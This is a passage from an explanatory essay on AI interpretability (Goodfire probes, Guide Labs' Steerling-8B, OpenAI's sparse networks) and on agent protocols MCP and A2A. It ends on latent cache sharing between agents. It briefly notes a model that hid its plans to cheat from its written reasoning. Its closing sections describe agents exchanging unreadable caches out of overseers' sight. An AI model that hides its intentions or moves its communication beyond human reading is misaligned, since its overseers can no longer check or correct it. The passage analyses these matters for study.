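If the engineers set the limit at 0.5, the probe flags the first message. Two Goodfire employees told the podcast Latent Space that the probe adds almost no delay, because the model has to compute the activity anyway. The Japanese internet company Rakuten has used Goodfire's probes to detect personal data in a live product.

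*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. This limitation doesn't matter to Rakuten, which only needs to know whether a message contains personal data, but it would matter a great deal to a lender that wanted to know whether its network had used an applicant's race.

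Goodfire's most impressive result for a customer came from a network that Prima Mente had trained on epigenetic data, which concern chemical changes that affect how genes work. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that its researchers found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by examining this network. The network had relied heavily on the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood. Laboratories can measure these lengths without the network, so Prima Mente's opaque model led to a readable measurement that other scientists can test. Studies of more patients are needed to show whether doctors can rely on it.

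Other results are harder to assess. Goodfire says it halved a language model's hallucinations, or invented facts, by using interpretability during training. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, told SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) that Goodfire's tools had helped his team extract new biological concepts from its DNA model, Evo 2. Goodfire also lists Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic as partners, though they may not be paying customers.

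Goodfire's newer platform, Silico, costs companies $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Research projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can cost more than $1 million. About 2,900 Silico users would bring in the equivalent of 1 percent of Datadog's 2025 revenue each year.

Investors expect a much larger business. Goodfire raised $7 million in 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, a total of $207 million. The last round valued the company at $1.25 billion. Anthropic invested in the 2025 round, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told SVDaily that this kind of research was "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. An AI developer may invest because it wants the research to succeed, so these sums are weak evidence of what ordinary customers will pay.

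### How much of a network people can read

Goodfire's prospects depend on how much of an ordinary network its tools can explain. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher there, argued that networks are much more readable than most people in the field believe. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he concluded that an often-cited neuron in an image model detects pointy objects, since it responds to foxes' faces, the fronts of cars, cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. Its response to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars had seemed to show that networks combine unrelated ideas.

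He then took a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and estimated that about 70 percent had one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 percent of the model's neurons. Sampling error alone would put the new figure between about 66 and 74 percent, but the larger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning, since a label like "pointy objects" covers many different things. The blogger thezvi also warns, in *I Can See Everything*, that Cammarata's figures for newer models are not directly comparable with the 1.7 percent.

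Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. A neuron for pointy objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that, with earlier methods, different teams got different maps of the same model, and the maps were generally no better than simpler methods for tasks such as detecting lies.

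### A language model with named concepts

Guide Labs tries to avoid these problems by building the readable parts into the model before training. Its Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters. Like other language models, it converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, which an ordinary model would compare directly with each word in its vocabulary to choose the next one. Steerling first rebuilds the list as a sum:

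list = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

Guide Labs used software to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". Its model also learned roughly 100,000 unlabelled concepts. Each prediction uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts don't capture.

Because the final step only adds, each concept contributes a definite number of points to each possible word:

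points = activation × fit between the concept and the word

Activation runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the model is using the concept. In the invented example below, the model has to complete "Lions hunt on the open …".

| | Activation | Fit with "plain" | Points | Fit with "sea" | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African wildlife (labelled) | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Marine life (labelled) | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
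| Concept 4,127 (discovered) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Remainder | | | 0.5 | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 4.6 | | 1.9 |

"Plain" scores highest, mostly because of the African wildlife concept. If an engineer set the activation of the marine life concept to 1, the score for "plain" would fall to 3.7 and the score for "sea" would rise to 6.4. Clarity, Guide Labs' chat product, offers users a similar control. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) asked it about the fauna of Africa, amplified the concept "Marine Sea Life" and got an answer about fish. In practice, Steerling also adds the chosen concept at earlier stages of its computation, so nobody can work out the full effect from such a table.

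Steerling can also trace an answer to words in the prompt. The software gradually replaces a blank with the real word and adds up the changes in the output. Steerling learned to write by filling in blanks, so it treats a blank as missing information. Ordinary models have never learned what a blank means, so their response to one may be misleading.

Guide Labs said in its launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that it could trace the training data that "drove the output". To connect an answer with its training data, the software searches for passages that the model represents in a similar way. Madsen and colleagues write in the later technical report that this search finds similar passages but doesn't show that any of them influenced the answer.

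### How much of Steerling is legible

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88 percent of Steerling's predictions before it learns to follow instructions. They calculate this as

(labelled + discovered) ÷ (labelled + discovered + remainder)

ignoring minus signs. For the word "plain", the labelled concepts contribute 3.5 points in total, the discovered concept 0.6 and the remainder 0.5, so the share is 4.1 ÷ 4.6, or 89 percent. But if the labelled concepts had contributed 0.6 and the discovered one 3.5, the share would still be 89 percent, although most of the prediction would have come from a concept that nobody had named.

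The table also doesn't show why the model set African wildlife to 0.9. Many layers of an ordinary neural network compute that value, and people can't follow them. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. Steerling is legible only in its last step, which has named parts that an ordinary language model lacks.

They could have removed the remainder and forced every prediction through the concepts. In small trial runs, this reduced capability so much that they kept the remainder.

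### The benchmark results

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, compares Steerling with six open models of similar size. The scores below are percentages, and the average covers seven tests.

| Model | Training computation, Steerling = 1 | Average | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
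| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |

The six rivals average 57.8, so Steerling scores about 11 percent lower with less computation. It beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but both date from 2023, and none of the rivals is newer than early 2025. LLaDA is the most similar model because it was also trained to fill in blanks. It used about twice as much computation as Steerling and scored ten points higher.

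Steerling's training, rather than its use of concepts, may explain that gap. Madsen and colleagues attribute the model's early weakness in maths and programming to a shortage of suitable training text, and its loss of general knowledge to a training schedule that blanked out too many words. They corrected both problems in a final stage of training, which tripled the maths score. After they trained the model to follow instructions, however, it averaged 33.6 on another set of tests, while LLaDA averaged 54.7.

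### Whether legibility improves with size

A better test of the legibility penalty is to train pairs of models that differ only in whether they have the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues did this at many sizes, with the largest models using up to about a thousand times as much computation as the smallest. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays constant as models get larger.

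This is encouraging, but the smallest models skew the comparison. Every model used the same library of concepts, which took up about 89 percent of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4 percent of Steerling. Small models with the layer therefore did unusually badly, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it would be among large models. The experiment still suggests that a developer with a big enough model could add such a layer with little loss in performance.

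They also claim that legibility improves as models grow. In their tests, four measures improved with more computation: how well the model detects labelled concepts, how well it keeps labelled and discovered concepts separate, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and whether the words closest to a concept match its label.

The evidence is weakest on how well Steerling keeps its concepts separate, where a lower score is better. Steerling scored 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 forecast from total computation but worse than the 0.62 forecast when model size and the amount of training text were treated separately. The score worsened to 2.86 after Steerling was trained to follow instructions, although two of the other measures improved slightly.

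These measures test whether the concept layer does what its designers intended, not whether an auditor or customer could predict a large model's behaviour better than a small one's. Another AI model rated how well words matched their labels, and gave Steerling an average of about 3.8 out of 5.

### Do the concepts cause the answer?

A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to display certain concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no effect on its decisions. OpenAI encountered a similar problem when a model learned to write out its reasoning without mentioning its plans to cheat.

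The objection is wrong about Steerling's last step. Every prediction passes through the sum, so changing a concept's activation there changes a word's score by exactly the amount in the table. But a concept can have a real effect and a misleading label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. If a recruiter's model relied on it, the trace would show that sports had mattered but not that gender might have. To discourage this, the researchers often replaced the model's own estimates with the correct labels during training, but they phased this out so that the model would learn to work without those labels.

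When the researchers first tried changing Steerling's concepts, roughly a third never activated, however strongly they were pushed. The researchers then trained Steerling to respond to these changes, and its score for expressing a chosen concept in fluent text rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 with the earlier version.

Plant and Guo accept that a prompt can often substitute for amplifying a concept, but argue that suppressing concepts is more valuable. In their demonstration, Clarity described a computer scientist as a man until they suppressed "Person-Role Nouns", after which the description was gender-neutral. They say this should increase confidence in using the chatbot for hiring. However, the demonstration shows only that the wording changed, and a model that avoids the word "he" could still rank women lower. Guide Labs has published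 Steerling's parameters, so outside researchers can test for that bias.

### OpenAI's sparse networks

In November 2025 OpenAI published experiments with a design that makes much more of the network readable. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every part of one layer can influence every part of the next. OpenAI's researchers removed most of these connections by forcing most of the parameters to zero during training. In the sparsest models, about one connection in a thousand remained.

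They then looked for the smallest group of parts, called a circuit, that could still do a simple task. One task was to end a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. An engineer can follow these steps almost as she would a short program.

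*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit and left everything else in place, the model did much worse at the task, which is direct evidence that the circuit caused the answer. Nobody had given the model labels in advance that it could imitate.

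A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers could explain a substantial share of the remaining connections one at a time, which they could not do for ordinary networks.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. AI chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers, so they save little time when most of the numbers are zero. At the same ratio, a sparse version of IBM's $10 million Granite model would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, and customers would pay a similar multiple for each answer. No company could sell a general-purpose chatbot at that price today, though OpenAI's models were small and better methods might reduce the extra computation. OpenAI also trained sparse models with connections to an ordinary one, which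 might let engineers study selected behaviour without replacing the whole model.

### What buyers are paying for

Guide Labs raised $9 million in its first large round of investment (Chowdhry 2025, *Guide Labs*), about 4 percent of Goodfire's total. Clarity was still an invitation-only research preview in June 2026, and its launch announcement named no customers.

| | Datadog | Goodfire | Guide Labs |
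|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer can read | steps around the model | patterns inside an existing model | the last step of a new model |
| Money | $3.43 billion in revenue in 2025 | $207 million from investors | $9 million from investors |
| Customers | more than 30,000, mostly for ordinary monitoring | a few named companies and research institutes | none named |

Revenue and investment aren't directly comparable, and Datadog is a much older company. LangChain, a start-up whose main paid product traces and tests AI agents, is closer to Goodfire's age. It raised $125 million in October 2025 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, the same valuation Goodfire received four months later. So investors take interpretability seriously, but customers are spending most of their money on tools that record what opaque systems do.

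Tracing works with any model, so the online shop can buy a tracing product and still use the most capable model it can afford. It can also check within days whether the product finds faults. To use Steerling, the shop would have to accept a weaker model, and its engineers would have no easy way to confirm that a concept's label is accurate. Goodfire's customers also keep their existing models. Its best results come from science, where understanding what a network has learned may be worth more than the network's predictions.

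Cheap traces may reduce the demand for legible designs. Suppose the shop's agent fails 100 times a month, and traces show that 80 of the failures come from outdated pages, broken tools or unclear instructions. Once engineers fix those, a fully legible model could prevent at most the other 20. If it were less capable and caused 30 new failures a month, the shop would be better off with the opaque model.

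## Protocols through which AI agents communicate

The online shop's agent in the last section searched only the shop's own pages and database. To use another company's software or hand work to another company's agent, it would need a message format that both sides support. Since late 2024, companies have adopted two public text formats for this, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), without any law requiring them to. Researchers have also found ways for language models to exchange their internal numbers directly, which is usually faster than text and sometimes more accurate.

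### Why companies share an interface

If 20 companies want to exchange messages and every pair invents its own format, they need 190 formats (20 × 19 ÷ 2). If they agree on one format, each company builds a single connector.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) analyses products that, like the telephone, become more useful to each owner as other people get them. Suppose a connector costs 6 units of money to build, and each company it reaches is worth 1. A company that joins three others loses 3, while one that joins ten others gains 4. Each of those ten also gains 1, which the newcomer can't charge them for. A common format may therefore never get started, but once it is widespread, most companies have a strong reason to adopt it. Anthropic and Google helped their formats through the early stage by giving away the specifications and the software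 to use them.

Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks tend to resist compatibility, while those with small networks tend to favour it. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, a rival to A2A, merged into it in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

Network effects explain why companies want a common, documented format, but the format doesn't have to be readable by people. Readability becomes valuable when something goes wrong between two companies and they have to work out who was at fault.

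### A tool call in MCP

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to connect AI applications with tools and data. A tool's owner runs a program, called a server, that accepts requests in the MCP format. In the example below, the shop's agent requests a parcel's location from a courier company's server. The example is invented and slightly shortened, but follows the July 2026 version of MCP.

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
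Mcp-Name: track_parcel
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "track_parcel",
   "arguments": {"parcel": "HX-4471"},
   "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
     {"name": "shop-agent", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

A reader who has never seen MCP can tell that a program called "shop-agent" asked to track parcel HX-4471. The lines at the top of the message repeat the operation's name so that a company's gateway can block or count requests without reading the rest. Servers must reject a request if the two names don't match, so a caller can't get a deletion past the gateway by labelling it as a search.

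The release candidate of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, so each request now identifies its sender. In the previous version, two programs identified themselves to each other once, at the start of a session, and the server issued a session number that every later request had to carry. An engineer who found one of those requests in a log had to look up the start of the session to learn which program had sent it. The maintainers removed sessions mainly so that any of a company's machines could answer any request, which makes large services cheaper and more reliable. The requests became easier to read as a side effect.

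The same change lets a server keep track of something like a shopping basket by giving it a number. The model includes that number in later requests, where an engineer can see it. But a server can also ask the client to store a block of data and send it back. In the release candidate's example, the block begins "eyJzdGVwIjox", which a standard decoder turns into a step number and three file names. If the server's owner encrypted the block, nobody else could read it.

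The new version also standardizes the names of the labels that link related requests. With OpenTelemetry, the open format for traces, an engineer can follow a tool call from the AI application to the server and on to whatever the server calls next.

### A request in A2A

A2A is for giving work to another agent instead of calling a particular tool. An agent first reads the other's "agent card", which lists what it can do. It then sends a message such as this one, in which the shop's agent arranges a return:

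```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "SendMessage",
 "params": {"message": {
   "messageId": "m-118", "role": "ROLE_USER",
   "parts": [{"text":
     "Collect parcel HX-4471 from the customer on 05/06."}]}}}
```

Suppose the shop is British and means 5 June, but the courier is American and sends a driver on 6 May, when nobody is home. Both companies have a copy of the message, and their staff can see that the date was ambiguous. They might agree that the shop will pay for the wasted trip and write out the month in future. If the agents had exchanged lists of numbers, each company could have blamed the other's agent, and neither could have proved it.

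A2A's first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a change that forced developers to rewrite the code that reads messages. Each part of a message used to carry a "kind" label, such as "text", but programs now recognise the kind from the field's name. Version 1.0 also lets companies sign their agent cards cryptographically, so the shop can verify that a card comes from the courier, though not that the courier's agent is any good.

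### Readable messages between opaque agents

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the participating agents as "potentially opaque" and aims to let them cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. For example, a shop can read the messages a courier's agent sends but not the instructions that agent follows or how it chooses a driver. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents this as a privacy benefit, because companies don't have to reveal proprietary logic.

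A2A would probably have far fewer users without this principle. AI developers already hide their models' reasoning from paying customers, so they are unlikely to show it to a competitor's agent. The drawback is that a readable message can still be misleading. If the courier's agent replies that no driver is free until Friday, the shop can check whether one comes on Friday, but not whether the courier gave Thursday's driver to a bigger customer. The stated reason is therefore a credence attribute.

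Companies can at least easily monitor the messages their agents exchange with other companies' agents. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* lists Datadog and Chronosphere, which both sell monitoring software, as partners.

### Adoption and governance

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Connects | an AI application to tools and data | one agent to another |
| Released by | Anthropic, November 2024 | Google, April 2025 |
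| Latest major version | 28 July 2026 | 1.0, March 2026 |
| Reported adoption | close to 500 million downloads a month | more than 150 organisations |

The download figure comes from the final release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026) and covers the main software kits for building MCP programs. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Neither number measures how many people or companies use MCP, because automated systems often download the same software again each time they build a program. A more direct sign of use comes from the monitoring company Honeycomb, which reports that agents now make nearly 20 percent of its customers' interactive queries. However, this is only one company, and its report appeared in a promotional quote for the release.

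The A2A figure comes from the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), which also reports active use in several industries. An organisation can support a standard without using it much, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all built A2A into their cloud platforms. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) recommends it for agents that work across company boundaries, where a common format is most useful.

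A company that builds on a competitor's format risks having the competitor change it to suit its own products. Google reduced this risk for A2A in June 2025 by donating it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects (Google, *A year of open collaboration*, 2026). Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding members. MCP later moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, and its July 2026 version was the first under that foundation (noze, *MCP 2026-07-28*, 2026). A2A has since joined the Agentic AI Foundation too.

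MCP's maintainers now have to wait at least twelve months between marking a feature as obsolete and removing it. They also can't finalise a change to the standard until a public test suite covers it. So a buyer can test whether a product follows the standard, which is much easier than checking claims about how well a developer can monitor its model.

### How two models can skip the text

When a transformer processes a token, each of its layers computes two vectors, a key and a value, and stores them in the key-value cache. To produce the next token, the model compares its current state with the stored keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, then combines their values.

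When one model sends another a text message, the sender has to write it one token at a time, and the receiver has to read it and compute its own cache. Sending the sender's cache instead avoids most of this work. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cache-to-Cache* with pairs of small open models, training an extra network, called a fuser, to convert the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use and combine it with the receiver's own. The table shows the average time per question on a general knowledge test, with a sender of 0.5 billion parameters and a receiver of 0.6 billion.

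| Step | Text | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Sender reads the question | 21 ms | 20 ms |
| Sender writes notes, or fuser converts the cache | 1,312 ms | 90 ms |
| Receiver reads | 32 ms | 27 ms |
| Receiver writes the answer | 231 ms | 308 ms |
| Total | 1,596 ms | 445 ms |

The receiver answered 35.5 percent of the questions correctly alone, 41.0 percent with the sender's notes and 42.9 percent with the sender's cache. Across four tests and three senders, accuracy was on average 3 to 5 percentage points higher with caches than with notes.

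Models this small write poor notes, which makes text easier to outperform. When Fu and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, the notes lowered the receiver's score by 6 points, while the cache raised it by 5. The fuser had 478 million parameters, nearly as many as either model, and each pair of models needs its own fuser.

### Four agents with one model

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that avoids the fuser by giving every agent the same model. A planner, a critic and a refiner work on a problem in turn, and then a solver writes the answer. The first three use latent reasoning, so they pass their caches to the next agent instead of writing text. The results below are for a model with 8 billion parameters.

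| Test | Correct, text | Correct, LatentMAS | Tokens, text | Tokens, LatentMAS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 92.3% | 93.8% | 2,324 | 860 | 3.2 times |
| Medical exam | 75.0% | 75.3% | 4,260 | 1,555 | 2.1 times |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 69.5% | 74.6% | 3,695 | 1,164 | 2.8 times |
| Competition maths, 2024 | 53.3% | 56.7% | 38,596 | 8,953 | 4.1 times |
| Competition maths, 2025 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 45,088 | 8,699 | 3.8 times |

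The savings in time and tokens are large and consistent, but the gains in accuracy are mostly small. The 2024 competition has 30 problems, so the improvement there is one more correct answer.

Zou and colleagues also calculate how much more a vector could express than a token. If each of a vector's d numbers can independently signal yes, no or neither, the vector has 3^d possible meanings, whereas a token is one of V words or word parts. Matching one vector would therefore take at least

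d × log 3 ÷ log V

tokens. For this model, with d = 4,096 and V of about 152,000, that comes to 377. This is a theoretical capacity, and nothing shows that the agents use more than a fraction of it. In practice LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as text.

Zou and colleagues tested a design that a company might prefer, which keeps the agents' written reasoning and speeds up only the messages between them. It scored 90.1 percent on school maths, 68.0 on programming and 71.2 on the medical exam, worse than using text throughout. The improvements in accuracy therefore depended on giving up written reasoning as well.

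LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes a text version of its thoughts, to help engineers find mistakes. In one example, a doll costs as much as three action figures, but the refiner also added the price of a toy car in its text, and the solver's total was $54 instead of $50. Zou and colleagues checked 100 such texts by hand and found that the text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and wrong in 18 of the 20 cases where the final answer was wrong.

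That is useful for debugging, but the text is still an after-the-fact explanation, because the next agent receives the cache, not the text. A confusing question could cause the model to make a mistake in both versions for different reasons. Writing the text also uses up the time that LatentMAS saves, so a company would probably turn on debug mode only for a sample of its traffic.

### Models from different developers

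Exchanging caches between different models is harder. Two models may split the same sentence into different tokens, have different numbers of layers and use their vectors in unrelated ways. *Agent Primitives* (2026) avoids these problems by using the same model for all its agents. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a translation step.

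Translators have improved quickly. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reduced the 956 MB fuser to 13 MB and let the two models work from different documents, which Cache-to-Cache did not allow. In early experiments, it was 8.5 times faster than communicating in text. The method in *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no training and cuts the wait for the receiver's first token by a factor of up to 12.2.

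*Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (Yun, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test across different model families. Caches were sent in both directions between models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Earlier methods failed almost completely, scoring 7 percent or less on school maths, partly because they matched up the wrong tokens. For example, the Alibaba model treats "unbelievable" as one token, while the Mistral model splits it into three. The new method matches tokens by where they end in the text and scored between 55 and 89 percent, but receivers that read the original text scored between 86 and 95 percent.

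With long documents, one cache transfer was 10.7 times faster than having the receiver read the text. The receiver also takes on the sender's interpretation of the text, which can raise or lower its accuracy. Meta's model improved from 83 to 90 percent on a science test when it received a cache from the larger Mistral model. The Mistral model's score on the same test fell from 93 to 81 percent when it received a cache from Meta's model.

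All these methods need access to a model's internal state. Engineers have this access if they own the model or run an open one, but a customer who uses a closed model over the internet normally receives only text.

### What happened when the web gave up text

In 2015 the web got a faster format, HTTP/2, that people can't read directly. Browsers had been requesting pages in HTTP/1.1, a text format in which a request for a site's home page begins "GET / HTTP/1.1". HTTP/2 can express the method, the type of connection and the page in three bytes, 82 87 84 in hexadecimal.

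HTTP/2 also lets one connection carry many requests at once, so a small file no longer has to wait behind a large one. A browser that sends the same long header with every request can replace each repeat with a single byte. Google reported in 2009 that SPDY, an early version of the protocol, loaded popular sites up to 55 percent faster in its tests. In 2012, the engineer Guy Podjarny compared SPDY with ordinary encrypted connections on 500 real sites and found a gain of only about 4.5 percent.

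Engineers can still read the traffic because a published table gives the meaning of each code. Browsers' developer tools and the free program Wireshark use this table to turn the bytes back into words, although a third party would also need the encryption keys. The translation is exact, whereas minifying web code permanently removes names and comments. MCP messages can travel over HTTP/2 and still be readable when they arrive. A2A offers a binary version of its messages that keeps the same named fields.

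Nobody could publish such a table for a model's cache, because no person decided what its numbers should mean. A standard that specified the order of the layers and the size of each vector could let programs exchange caches, but it wouldn't help people read them. Yun and colleagues recovered some of the content by prompting the receiving model to restate a question it had received only as a cache. But the restatement can contain errors, and to rely on it, an engineer would have to trust the model she was investigating.

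### Where text is likely to last

Text has several advantages when agents belong to different companies, especially rivals. It works with any model, whereas pairwise translators can require more resources as the number of models grows, according to *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026). If 150 organisations each used a different model, they would need 150 × 149 = 22,350 one-way translators, and would have to update many of them whenever someone changed models. With a shared vector format, they would need only 300, two for each model. Researchers have proposed such a format, but the companies would first have to agree on it and give the translators access to their models.

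A cache can also reveal too much. In LatentMAS it contains everything the agent has read and its latent reasoning, so a shop that sent its cache to a courier might also send its private instructions and other customers' details. Fu and colleagues suggest that caches could improve privacy because they contain no explicit text, but the restated questions show that a receiver can recover some of the original text.

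Caches are also large. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Yun and colleagues tested, caches about 131 kilobytes per token. A 1,000-token message takes up about 4 kilobytes as text and 131 megabytes as a cache. The cache would take about a second to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Fu and colleagues ran their timing tests on a single processor, so their results don't include that delay.

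Finally, people sometimes have to approve an agent's actions beforehand. An MCP server can pause and show the user a prompt such as "Delete 3 files?", which the user couldn't answer if it arrived as a cache instead of text.

These advantages mostly disappear inside one company. All its agents can run the same model on neighbouring machines with fast connections, so they need no translator, and they have no trade secrets to hide from each other. The company keeps all the savings in time and computing, and customers can't see what it gave up. Its engineers would lose the messages they read to find faults, which is a real drawback. Investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face relied heavily on what OpenAI's agents had written. But a company that has never had such an incident may notice only that its system became three or four times faster.

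A2A would not prevent a company's agents from exchanging caches with each other instead of text. For example, twenty of a courier's agents could settle a matter this way before another agent answered the shop in plain English.
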